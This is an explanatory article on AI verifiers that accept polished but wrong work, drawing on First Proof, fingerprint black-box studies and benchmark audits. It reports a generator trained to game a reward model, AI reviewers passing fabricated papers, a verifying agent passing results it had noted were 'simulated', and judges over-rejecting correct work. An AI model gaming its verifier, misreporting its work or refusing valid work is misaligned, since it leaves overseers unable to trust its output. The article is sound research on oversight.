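# When AI verifiers accept polished but wrong work: measuring and limiting false acceptance

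## What it means for a verifier to accept wrong work

An AI verifier is an AI system that checks work, usually the output of another AI system, and decides whether to accept it. Developers and researchers use verifiers to grade tests, screen answers before a person reads them, and decide which answers to reward when training a new model, because people are too slow and expensive to do all of this by hand. A verifier can err by rejecting good work, which wastes effort, or by accepting bad work, which is usually worse because people then have little reason to check it again. Fingerprint examiners make the second kind of error when they declare a match between prints from two different people, and over the past two decades forensic scientists have begun to measure how often that happens.

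In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose solutions they held back for about a week. Google DeepMind attempted them with Aletheia, a research agent in which one component writes proofs and another checks them. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that problem 7 took far more computation than they had seen before, partly because proofs needed more rounds to pass the checking component. One version of the agent eventually produced a proof that passed. The team then asked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think model to review the proof line by line as an expert peer reviewer and search for unstated assumptions. The model could answer "correct", "wrong" or "fixable". It chose "fixable", the verdict for a proof whose core approach is sound, and revised the proof.

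Experts rated the result "Critically Flawed". Both arguments in the proof relied on the claim that if a symmetry pairs off all the points of a shape, then the shape's Euler characteristic, a number computed from the shape, must be even. That claim follows from a multiplication rule that requires certain finiteness conditions, and the proof used the rule without establishing them. The reviewing model rejected an attempt at problem 3 as wrong, but it accepted this proof, even though it had instructions to look for unstated assumptions like this one.

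OpenAI's models failed in the same way. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, gave the same flawed proof to three checking set-ups built on GPT-5.4 and Codex. All three repeatedly accepted it and tended to reject a correct proof of the same problem by Aletheia's other version. Sun's explanation is that the flawed proofs present false statements in a rigorous-looking format, on matters the checking model does not know well. Polish is the general word for features such as fluency, layout, a confident tone and silence about problems, which make an output look good without making it correct.

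Polished work can mislead people too. OpenAI used ChatGPT to help verify its attempts at the First Proof problems and at first thought its proof of problem 2 was probably right, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the organizers' own trials had produced confident proofs of all ten problems, of which two were correct.

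### The four possible outcomes

The generator is the AI system that produces the output being checked. The verifier is whatever decides whether to accept that output: a language model acting as an AI judge, a suite of software tests, a program that checks formal proofs, or a person. Some AI judges are agentic, meaning they can run code, query data and open files as well as read. Ground truth is whether the output is in fact right, known independently of the verifier under test.

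The answer key's independence matters because a verifier that helps write the key will accept work that repeats its own mistakes. Even an independent key can be wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) compared an AI-built key with the conclusions of human readers on 60 cases and found that they differed on 18. In one case, the key listed an application as approved because it met a rule on transformer capacity, but the readers rejected it under an eligibility clause in a later regulation. Experts can also disagree about what "correct" requires. Of the seven experts Feng and colleagues consulted on problem 8, five accepted Aletheia's proof and two wanted more detail, though none found an error in the argument.

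Once the ground truth is known, every verdict falls into one of four categories. The counts below come from *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks. Human annotators regraded 450 answers without seeing the AI judge's verdicts.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | True acceptance: 203 | False rejection: 9 | True acceptance rate: 203/212 = 96% |
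| **Output is wrong** | False acceptance: 22 | True rejection: 216 | False acceptance rate: 22/238 = 9% |

The true acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Papers often call the false acceptance rate the false positive rate, and it equals one minus the true negative rate. These labels vary between papers. Sun, for example, counts an accepted wrong proof as a false negative, so comparing numbers requires first checking which error each label refers to.

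The 9% also depends on how the annotators' sample was built. It held 225 answers that the judge had accepted and 225 that it had rejected, regardless of the proportions in the full benchmark. Suppose the judge had accepted 900 of every 1,000 benchmark answers, and the share of wrong answers in each group matched the sample. About 88 of the 900 accepted answers and 96 of the 100 rejected answers would then be wrong. The judge would have accepted 88 of 184 wrong answers, or 48% rather than 9%.

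Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this sort of thing even when the sample is fair. Accuracy mixes the two rows of the table in proportion to the base rate, the share of outputs that are correct before any check:

accuracy = base rate × true acceptance rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false acceptance rate)

When most outputs are correct, the wrong ones have little effect on a verifier's accuracy. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, a verifier that accepts 882 of those and half of the 100 wrong ones is 93% accurate. That matches the judge's accuracy in the table, yet the verifier catches errors no better than a coin toss. A verifier that accepted everything would be 90% accurate.

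What the user actually suffers is a different product:

chance of a false acceptance = chance that the work is wrong × chance that wrong work passes

With the numbers above, 10% of outputs are wrong and the verifier accepts 50% of those, which gives 50 false acceptances per 1,000 outputs. If the generator is given harder tasks and 600 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same verifier will accept 300 wrong outputs. This assumes that errors on hard tasks are no more convincing than errors on easy ones, which is probably optimistic.

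In Sun's results, two verifiers had the same average accuracy but made different errors. The test had 21 proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid, and each verifier judged 18 correctly on average. One read each proof sentence by sentence. It accepted one invalid proof and failed to verify two valid ones. The other, Sun's own agent, must write out a justification for every step and find support for every outside theorem. It accepted no invalid proofs but failed to verify three valid ones. Ten invalid proofs are far too few to tell a false acceptance rate of one in ten from a rate of zero, but a reader who saw only the accuracy figures would not know that the rates might differ.

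### Where AI verifiers now decide things

A verifier probably has the most influence in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a generator attempts a problem, a verifier grades the attempt, and training reinforces the behavior that led to accepted attempts. A false acceptance therefore makes the generator more likely to repeat the mistake. Where a fixed rule cannot recognize every correct answer, developers may use a language model as the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in this kind of training, concludes that such models lean towards accepting, with exceptions.

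Benchmark grading needs more verdicts than people could practically supply. For *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow research integrity norms, two AI judges each marked 21,600 responses, while three human annotators labeled a sample of 1,000. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) describe AI judges spreading beyond computer science into the social sciences, without standard practices for checking that their scores are valid.

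In code review, the verifier compares a coding agent's work with a list of requirements, or rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined the mistakes leading models make when they verify the work of coding and research agents. In some verdicts, the models took partial evidence as proof that the agent had met the whole requirement. In others, they were too strict and imposed conditions that were not in the rubric.

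Verifiers also choose among attempts, and sometimes they decide whether a user sees an answer at all. Aletheia returned no answer on four of the ten First Proof problems. Its developers designed it to hold back in this way because they think many mathematicians would give up some problem-solving power for reliability. Teams of AI agents also have to decide whether to pass work on at every handoff. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 95 failed runs of such teams and labeled 44 of them "incorrect verification". In one of these, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The 44 in 95 figure does not estimate a false acceptance rate, because the sample contains only failures, and the labels came from a language model.

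These uses become harder to supervise as generators improve. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided, often by having a weaker but more trusted model judge a stronger one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied that arrangement on ARC, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from worked examples. In 89 to 100% of the false acceptances, the judge adopted the stronger model's rule and reran that model's own examples without testing the rule on the grid to be solved.

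### How fingerprint examiners compare prints

Fingerprint examiners have accepted or rejected matches based on resemblance for more than a century. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) describes the work. Sweat and oil on the fingertips leave copies of their fine ridges on whatever a person touches. A copy found at a crime scene is called a latent print, and it is often partial or smudged. The examiner compares it with an exemplar, a clean print taken from a known person with ink or a scanner.

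The examiner first decides whether the latent print is good enough to use. If so, the examiner compares its ridge features with those of a second print and weighs the result. The verdict can be identification (the prints come from the same source), exclusion (they come from different sources) or inconclusive. A second examiner then verifies the conclusion, although laboratories may skip this step for exclusions and inconclusive results. An identification corresponds to an AI verifier accepting work, so a false identification corresponds to a false acceptance.

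In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a latent print connected with the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon, and arrested him. He had nothing to do with the attacks. An FBI committee later recommended black-box studies, which give examiners cases with known answers and record only their conclusions.

### The demand for measured accuracy

The general principle came from *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers that advises the US president. The report noted that people had long hailed fingerprint analysis as infallible without adequate studies of its error rate, and that forensic examiners had told courts they were "100 percent certain". It required methods to have foundational validity, which means that empirical studies must show a method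 to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate, at levels that have been measured" and that suit the intended use. Repeatable means that the same examiner reaches the same conclusion again, and reproducible means that other examiners reach it too.

If a verification method consists of fully specified steps that leave little or no room for judgment, researchers can validate it step by step. If the crucial steps happen inside an examiner's head, researchers can only validate the method by having many examiners decide many cases with known answers and counting the errors. A formal proof checker can be validated more or less step by step. An AI judge needs to be tested the way examiners are, even though it runs on a computer, because nobody has written down the steps by which it reaches a verdict.

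PCAST said that long experience, certification, professional codes and consensus among practitioners cannot replace an error rate from relevant studies, and that without such a rate, an examiner's statement that two samples look alike has no value as evidence. Because a valid method can still go wrong in a particular case, PCAST also asked for proof that the individual examiner could apply the method reliably and had done so. It found fingerprint comparison to be a valid method, though with a false positive rate it called substantial, and found that bitemark analysis was not valid.

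The report drew objections from opposite sides. On the day of its release, the Department of Justice complained that it had ignored numerous published studies, according to a statement PCAST quotes in a later addendum. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, think the report's standard was too low. They note that its favorable verdict on fingerprints rested on two black-box studies, only one of them published in a peer-reviewed journal, and that researchers have added just one more since. Their more fundamental objection is that examiners follow no standard procedure. A study can then show that a group of examiners was accurate, but the result reflects an unknown mixture of personal strategies and is weak evidence of what the next examiner will do.

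### How far the comparison with AI carries

The two jobs are most alike in the judgment itself. An examiner assesses whether two patterns look sufficiently alike, and an AI judge in effect assesses whether an output looks sufficiently like correct work. Both are most vulnerable to wrong items that look right. In daily use neither gets much correction, because case files do not record the true source of a print and people seldom report that an accepted answer was wrong. An examiner or a developer can therefore grow confident over many years on very little evidence.

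Some AI research relies on automated judges without checking them against human judgment. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, a field that aims to predict when a model's answer is wrong. In 61 of them, an automated judge, sometimes a language model and sometimes a simpler text-matching rule, decided which answers were correct. Only 14 of those 61 compared the judge's decisions with people's.

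Unlike a fingerprint, a generator can adapt to whatever is checking it, whenever training rewards accepted outputs or a system keeps trying until something passes. Aletheia's flawed proof reached its readers by getting past a checker. An error rate measured on ordinary mistakes may therefore be too low for the mistakes that remain after such adaptation.

AI judges are easier to test repeatedly than human examiners. In the FBI's 2011 black-box study, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of fingerprints, and recruiting them took trust and goodwill. A researcher can run an AI judge on thousands of cases, then run it again with one detail changed. The AI judge's method can also be specified more exactly than an examiner's habits if someone records it, and Chehbouni and colleagues ask users to report the model version, the date of access and the prompt. Repeated testing measures errors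 but doesn't remove them. The set-ups in Sun's test accepted Aletheia's flawed proof in trial after trial.

A fingerprint examiner has an exemplar to compare with the print. A judge marking benchmark answers may likewise have a reference answer, but a verifier checking a new proof has none. Anyone testing that verifier also lacks a reference, so they need experts to establish whether the proof is correct, which is slow. For First Proof's second round, in June 2026, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves and, as Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports, still considered human referees essential.

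## Whether polish makes AI verifiers accept errors

The flawed proof from First Proof suggests that AI verifiers accept wrong work because it looks good. This combines three claims that need separate evidence. First, AI judges may lean towards accepting whatever they read. Second, polish may cause a judge to accept an error that it would have caught in a plainer version. Third, stronger generators may make errors that pass more often, whether or not polish is the reason. Any of these could be true without the others; for instance, a judge that accepts nearly everything would pass clumsy errors as readily as polished ones.

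### Whether AI judges lean towards accepting

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models 366 buggy Python programs from high-school assignments. Each model wrote feedback to help the student fix each program, and all 14 then judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models, marking 5,520 items valid and 453 invalid. An invalid item might suggest a wrong fix or refer to code that wasn't in the student's program.

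Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but their false acceptance rates on invalid feedback were typically above 75%. These errors had little effect on overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

Gemini 2.5-Pro behaved differently. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, less than any other. That could mean that it was better at telling valid from invalid feedback, or merely that it was stricter with all of it. A simple measure helps to distinguish the two:

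discernment = true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses at random. A judge that accepts 96% of valid and 75% of invalid feedback scores 0.21. Gemini 2.5-Pro scores 0.37, so it was stricter and better at telling valid feedback from invalid. The index does not measure lean. A verifier leans towards accepting if the share of wrong work it accepts is larger than the share of correct work it rejects. By that definition even Gemini 2.5-Pro leaned towards accepting, since it accepted 46.5% of wrong work and rejected 16.2% of correct work.

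Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports a similar tendency to accept answers in mathematics. Eight AI judges checked answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones.

Whether a verifier is more prone to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on its type, according to the studies that *Checking the Checkers* brings together. In one study on MATH-500, an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker, which compares the final answer with a reference, accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Such checkers mostly fail by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format, such as "0.5" where the reference has "1/2".

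Software tests tend to err toward acceptance instead, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. Tests written by a language model can err toward rejection. In one audit, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

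Some AI models also lean towards rejecting answers. AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model that scores answers, and a threshold can turn those scores into verdicts. In a study that *Checking the Checkers* cites, it accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. However, the researchers made the wrong answers by deliberately introducing errors, and a generator's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

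Code review provides further contrary evidence. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models read the task description and one of the programs, without running any tests, and said whether the program met the requirement. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy programs and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. All five models tended to reject programs on both HumanEval and MBPP. This tendency was weaker on QuixBugs, a smaller set of classic algorithms with known defects, where one model accepted 40% of the buggy programs and rejected 40% of the correct ones.

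GPT-4o was also one of the judges in the feedback experiment, so the lean probably comes from the task and the question as much as from the model. The errors also differ, since Jin and Chen's buggy programs mostly contained faults planted in short pieces of code, while the invalid feedback came from models' attempts at helpful feedback. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most.

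The wording of the prompt can greatly change how readily a verifier accepts or rejects work. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to explain its verdict and fix any fault, it rejected 77 more correct HumanEval programs, raising the share rejected from 26.2% to 73.2%. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to none. Overall, its discernment fell from 0.71 to 0.27.

The models' explanations suggest why they rejected correct code. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 of these explanations across all five models. Almost half attributed the rejection to an error in the program's logic, often without an example that would expose it, and another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task description. On HumanEval, however, asking Mistral-Small-3.1-24B for an explanation made it more lenient, raising the share of buggy programs it accepted from 6.7% to 14.6%.

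Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, found heavy over-rejection in an audit of a simulated flight-booking assistant. An AI judge had to decide whether the assistant had broken any of four policies, such as getting explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two of the researchers labeled the same 208 cases and disagreed on only one. In the other 207, they found violations in 42 (20%), while the judge flagged 159 (77%), raising 121 false alarms and missing 4 real violations. None of its alarms about the confirmation policy was right. The researchers set the standard themselves, but their near-perfect agreement makes it unlikely that the policies were too vague to apply.

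In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) saw a similar change with longer inputs. When six judges reviewed eight planned actions at a time instead of one or two, they rejected more of both the faulty and the sound plans and were worse at telling them apart.

The table puts these results on the same footing. For the booking assistant, accepting means finding no violation.

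| Verifier and task | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI judge, feedback on student code (Jain and colleagues) | over 75% | under 4% | about 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5-Pro, same task (Jain and colleagues) | 46.5% | 16.2% | 0.37 |
| One of eight AI judges at random, MATH-500 (Iyengar) | 50.7% | 6.9% | 0.42 |
| AI judge, MATH-500 (*Checking the Checkers*) | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
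| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 (*Checking the Checkers*) | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, corrupted answers (*Checking the Checkers*) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval, verdict only (Jin and Chen) | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval, explain and fix (Jin and Chen) | 0% | 73.2% | 0.27 |
| AI judge, booking policies (Mishra and colleagues) | 9.5% | 73.3% | 0.17 |

The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the verifiers. Still, the verifier in the first row is lenient and the one in the last row is strict, yet their discernment is almost equally poor. A team that noticed the first verifier's leniency and gave it a stricter prompt could easily end up with a verifier like the last one, and might mistake the drop in false acceptances for an improvement.

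False rejections can also make a system perform worse than it would without a verifier. Iyengar examined a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5%. When an AI verifier filtered those attempts at a fixed threshold, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected nearly a quarter of the correct solutions and the agent had no second attempt.

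### Whether polish itself causes acceptance

To measure the effect of polish, a test has to keep the content the same, change only the presentation and check whether the judge's response changes. A judge's record on ordinary outputs can't isolate this effect, because polished work is also more likely to be correct and polished errors may be subtler. The test also has to leave out notes and labels, which can sway the judge by signaling what to expect.

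In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They took solutions from an existing benchmark and had GPT-4o reword them, lengthen them, shorten them or reorder the text within a step. For example, "Compute the sum of the first three terms" became "Add the initial three numbers together". GPT-4o also checked that the mathematics stayed the same, and the researchers inspected any pair of original and edited text whose scores differed widely.

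The changes in wording moved the average scores of two models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered the Qwen model's average score by 0.78, but the Skywork model's by only 0.15. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models have largely overcome the preference for length and style that earlier researchers found in other reward models.

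This is good evidence against a simple preference for certain words, but weaker evidence about polish. GPT-4o's rewrites are fluent too, so the experiment mostly compared one tidy version with another. A hesitant or badly organized version of the same solution might have scored lower. The averages also cover all solutions, right and wrong, so they do not show whether wording matters more when the solution is wrong.

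Wording mattered much more after a generator had adapted to the verifier. In a second experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with the score of a smaller Skywork model as the only reward. The average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never went above about 4%. The researchers then gave the trained model problems from the 2025 competition and reworded its solutions.

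| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the model before training | 0.246 |
| From the model after training | 0.641 |
| From the model after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording the solutions removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Presentation therefore raised the scores of work that was probably almost all wrong. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it hardly reflects better mathematics, because so few answers were correct in training. Tiwari and colleagues describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed.

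The experiment never turned scores into verdicts, so the 43% is a share of a gain in score, not of false acceptances. It also comes from a single verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The researchers did not reword the untrained model's solutions for comparison, so they cannot rule out that rewording slightly lowers the score of any solution. The first experiment suggests that this effect is small, but it used a larger Skywork model.

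*Checking the Checkers* cites the result as evidence that process reward models reward surface form over logical validity. That seems too strong, because more than half of the gain did not depend on wording and the scores of ordinary solutions barely changed. A more cautious reading is that this verifier responded to some features of style, which had little effect until a generator was trained to produce them.

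Researchers have also tested judges on responses that contain no answer, only a symbol or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". Any acceptance of such a response is false. According to *Checking the Checkers*, OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0% of them on average and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, while two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B, accepted 66.8% and 80.6%. A stock opening resembles the start of careful work, which fits the idea that judges respond to appearance. But judges have also accepted a response consisting only of a colon, which has no polish, so some of these acceptances look more like malfunctions than like persuasion.

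Fabricated research papers are a more realistic test. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that nobody had run. Each paper used one of five strategies, or all five together:

- claiming extraordinary improvements over earlier methods
- choosing comparisons that favor the new method, and leaving measures of uncertainty out of the main table
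- adding elaborate statistics and promises of forthcoming code
- hiding a subtle gap in a proof
- polishing the presentation, with flawless cross-references, consistent terminology and professional typography

Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the fabricated papers but could not run experiments. To decide what score should count as acceptance, the researchers first had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. They set one threshold to match the conference's acceptance rate and another at the score above which human reviewers would accept a paper at least half the time. The models accepted the fabricated papers at rates of up to 82.0%.

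The reviewing models often raised concerns about research integrity in their comments and still gave scores high enough for acceptance. Wang and colleagues describe a verifying agent that likewise noted that distances were "simulated" but passed the result. Better error detection would not help much in such cases, because the verdict does not reflect the problems the verifier has already found. When Jiang and colleagues explicitly asked the reviewers to look for fabrication, the reviewers did barely better than chance at detecting it.

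The experiment shows that AI reviewers can accept fabricated work at a high rate, but it does not show that polish was the reason. Every paper used at least one strategy to make it more convincing, so there was no plain version for comparison. The 82.0% figure is also the highest rate, not the average. Invented results may have mattered more than typography, because a reviewer who can only read a paper has no direct way to tell a fabricated measurement from a real one, even when the presentation is plain.

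Two of the five strategies rely partly on omission, which also counts as polish. Suppose a coding agent cannot find a file it needs and doesn't mention this in its final report. A judge that reads only the report would see no sign of the problem. An agentic judge could search for the file, but only if it knew the file should exist.

### Whether stronger generators' errors pass more often

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models as both generators and verifiers and tested every pairing. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. The researchers kept eight of each model's responses to each problem, half of them correct where possible. The verifier received the problem and one response, without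 a reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

A strong generator fails mostly on hard problems, so comparing verifiers' decisions across all problems would confuse the generator's strength with the difficulty of the problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared how often verifiers accepted wrong solutions only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator.

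Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family and may make some of the same mistakes, which could exaggerate the difference in this pairing. But the general pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly all the verifiers, and further tests with reasoning models and a much larger open model showed the same trend. Using a stronger verifier did not solve the problem, because GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the generators became stronger.

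Zhou and colleagues think the reason is the kind of error each generator makes. Weak generators make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which produces a well-organized solution with a wrong answer. When the researchers had a separate language model check the solutions for surface errors, it found fewer in those from stronger generators.

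This explanation is close to the claim about polish, since a consistent, orderly argument is part of what makes work look good. But the comparison does not isolate presentation, because wrong solutions from two generators differ in their mistakes as well as their prose, and a subtle mistake would be hard to find even in a badly written solution.

Verifiers also reject more correct responses when problems are hard. They often work out their own answer and compare it with the response. On hard problems their own answer is more often wrong, and they then reject a correct response for disagreeing with it. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that verifiers in the same study rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The share of wrong responses they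 rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. A verifier checking a strong generator's work on hard problems may therefore accept most of the wrong responses and reject many of the correct ones.

Iyengar found that software tests, too, accept a larger share of the wrong programs written by stronger models, which repeats an earlier result by other researchers. Iyengar used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests, as the ground truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between success rate and false acceptance rate was 0.97, where 1 means identical orderings. The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, and Iyengar found the same ordering for three models on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems.

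Software tests run a program and compare its output with the expected output, so clear variable names and confident comments do not affect the result. Polish therefore cannot explain why GPT-4o's wrong programs passed more often. More likely, a strong model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs that the original tests leave out, whereas a weak model's fail on ordinary ones. If the same is true of proofs and reports, subtler errors cause some of the false acceptances that people blame on polish.

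Iyengar also tested 19 reward models on MATH-500 answers from two generators, Llama-3.1-8B and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B. With a fixed score threshold for passing, 16 of the 19 reward models passed the stronger generator's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, which is what chance would produce.

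The reward models gave the stronger generator higher scores overall, for correct and wrong answers alike. Suppose a threshold of 0.6 suits the weaker generator. If every answer by the stronger one scores 0.1 higher, wrong answers that would have scored 0.55 now pass. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the problem, because the reward model still separates correct from wrong answers as well as before. Iyengar's result covers only two generators from one family, and a count of 9 in 19 doesn't rule out a small remaining effect. But it does show that false acceptances can rise without the verifier getting worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

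The same might be true of the AI judges that Zhou and colleagues tested. Those judges accepted most correct solutions from every generator and nearly all of those from the strongest. If a judge only became more lenient towards strong generators, it would mainly accept more wrong solutions, because its acceptance rate for correct ones was already close to 100%. The published rates are as consistent with leniency as with a real loss of ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The difference matters in practice because a new threshold can correct leniency in a reward model, given enough answers that people have already checked. Test suites and AI judges that answer only "correct" or "incorrect" have no threshold to adjust, and if a judge's prompt is made stricter, most of the additional solutions it rejects may be correct.

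### What is established for each claim

Many AI judges lean towards accepting work, but some lean strongly towards rejecting it, and the same model's leaning can change with the task or the prompt. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will behave on a different task.

Nobody has yet shown that polish alone makes AI judges accept errors in ordinary use. Polish can raise a verifier's score, as the trained generator's reworded solutions show, but that evidence concerns one small reward model. A more direct test would give a judge rough and polished versions of the same wrong outputs, with the errors unchanged, and count how many of each version it accepts.

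The link between stronger generators and more false acceptances has the best support, because it appears in both AI judges and software tests. Polish may contribute when the verifier reads prose, but it cannot be the whole explanation. A false acceptance rate measured on a weak generator's errors will probably underestimate the rate for a stronger one, so anyone who replaces the generator needs to measure the rate again on the new generator's errors.

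## Building a test with convincing errors and giving it blind

A verifier's false acceptance rate depends on the task, the prompt and the generator, so anyone who relies on a verifier needs to test it on their own kind of work. Two large fingerprint studies are useful models for such a test.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. In 520 of the pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 pairs did not match, and the researchers based them on difficult comparisons from searches of an FBI database covering more than 58 million people. The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of matching pairs.

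In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 156 examiners and the FBI's newer, larger database. Each examiner received 80 non-matching pairs and 20 matching ones. False identifications made up 0.2% of the responses to non-matching pairs, and a single examiner made most of them. A larger database can return wrong prints that look more like the right one, but the researchers found no evidence that false identifications had become more common. The 0.2% is not strictly comparable with the earlier test's percentage, because it counts every response, including those where the examiner thought the print too poor to use.

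### Decide exactly what to test

One examiner made most of the false identifications in the 2025 study, so the overall rate of 0.2% is a poor guide to how often any particular examiner errs. An average across AI judges is likewise a poor guide to a particular judge. Even a model's name does not fully identify a verifier, because the same model can behave very differently with another prompt. Before starting, the tester should record the model version, its settings, the full prompt, the rules it applies, the tools it can use and the format in which it receives work. All of these should match the live system.

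An AI judge's verdict on one rule can change when it is given other rules as well. In November 2026, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked AI judges whether a response broke a rule, first giving them the rule alone and then within a larger set. In one case, a parent had asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the response called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it had only the rule against giving regulated advice. When it had 57 rules, including that one, from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, it found no violations.

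Almost all the inconsistencies went in this direction, and every judge became more inconsistent as the set of rules grew. Prompting the judges to use structured reasoning did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did. The experiment compares a judge's verdicts with each other, so an inconsistency does not prove that the lenient verdict was wrong. Some lenient verdicts are hard to defend, though. For example, GPT-OSS-120B, when given all 57 rules, passed a response that urged a "buzzed" person to take over driving from someone drunker.

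If a developer tests a judge one rule at a time and then puts all the rules into one prompt to save money, the live verifier will probably accept more violations than the test suggested. No simple correction for prompt length will fix this, because longer prompts can also make judges reject more. In Han, Yan and Zhang's experiment, judges rejected more plans, including sound ones, when they reviewed eight at a time.

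The verdicts available to a verifier also affect its answers. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a firearms examiner who had planned to answer "inconclusive" on a bullet-comparison test but chose the nearest definite answer, mistakenly believing that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive results. Similarly, if an AI judge may answer "unsure" in a test but must choose "correct" or "incorrect" in live use, the test is effectively measuring a different verifier.

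A judge may give different verdicts on the same item even when nothing in the setup changes. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), one judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. The tester should therefore run each item several times and use the verdicts as the live system would, counting each run separately if the system acts on a single verdict, or taking a majority of three if the system does. Repeated judging can be expensive. In another part of the same project, the judge calls cost more than twice as much as converting the files they checked.

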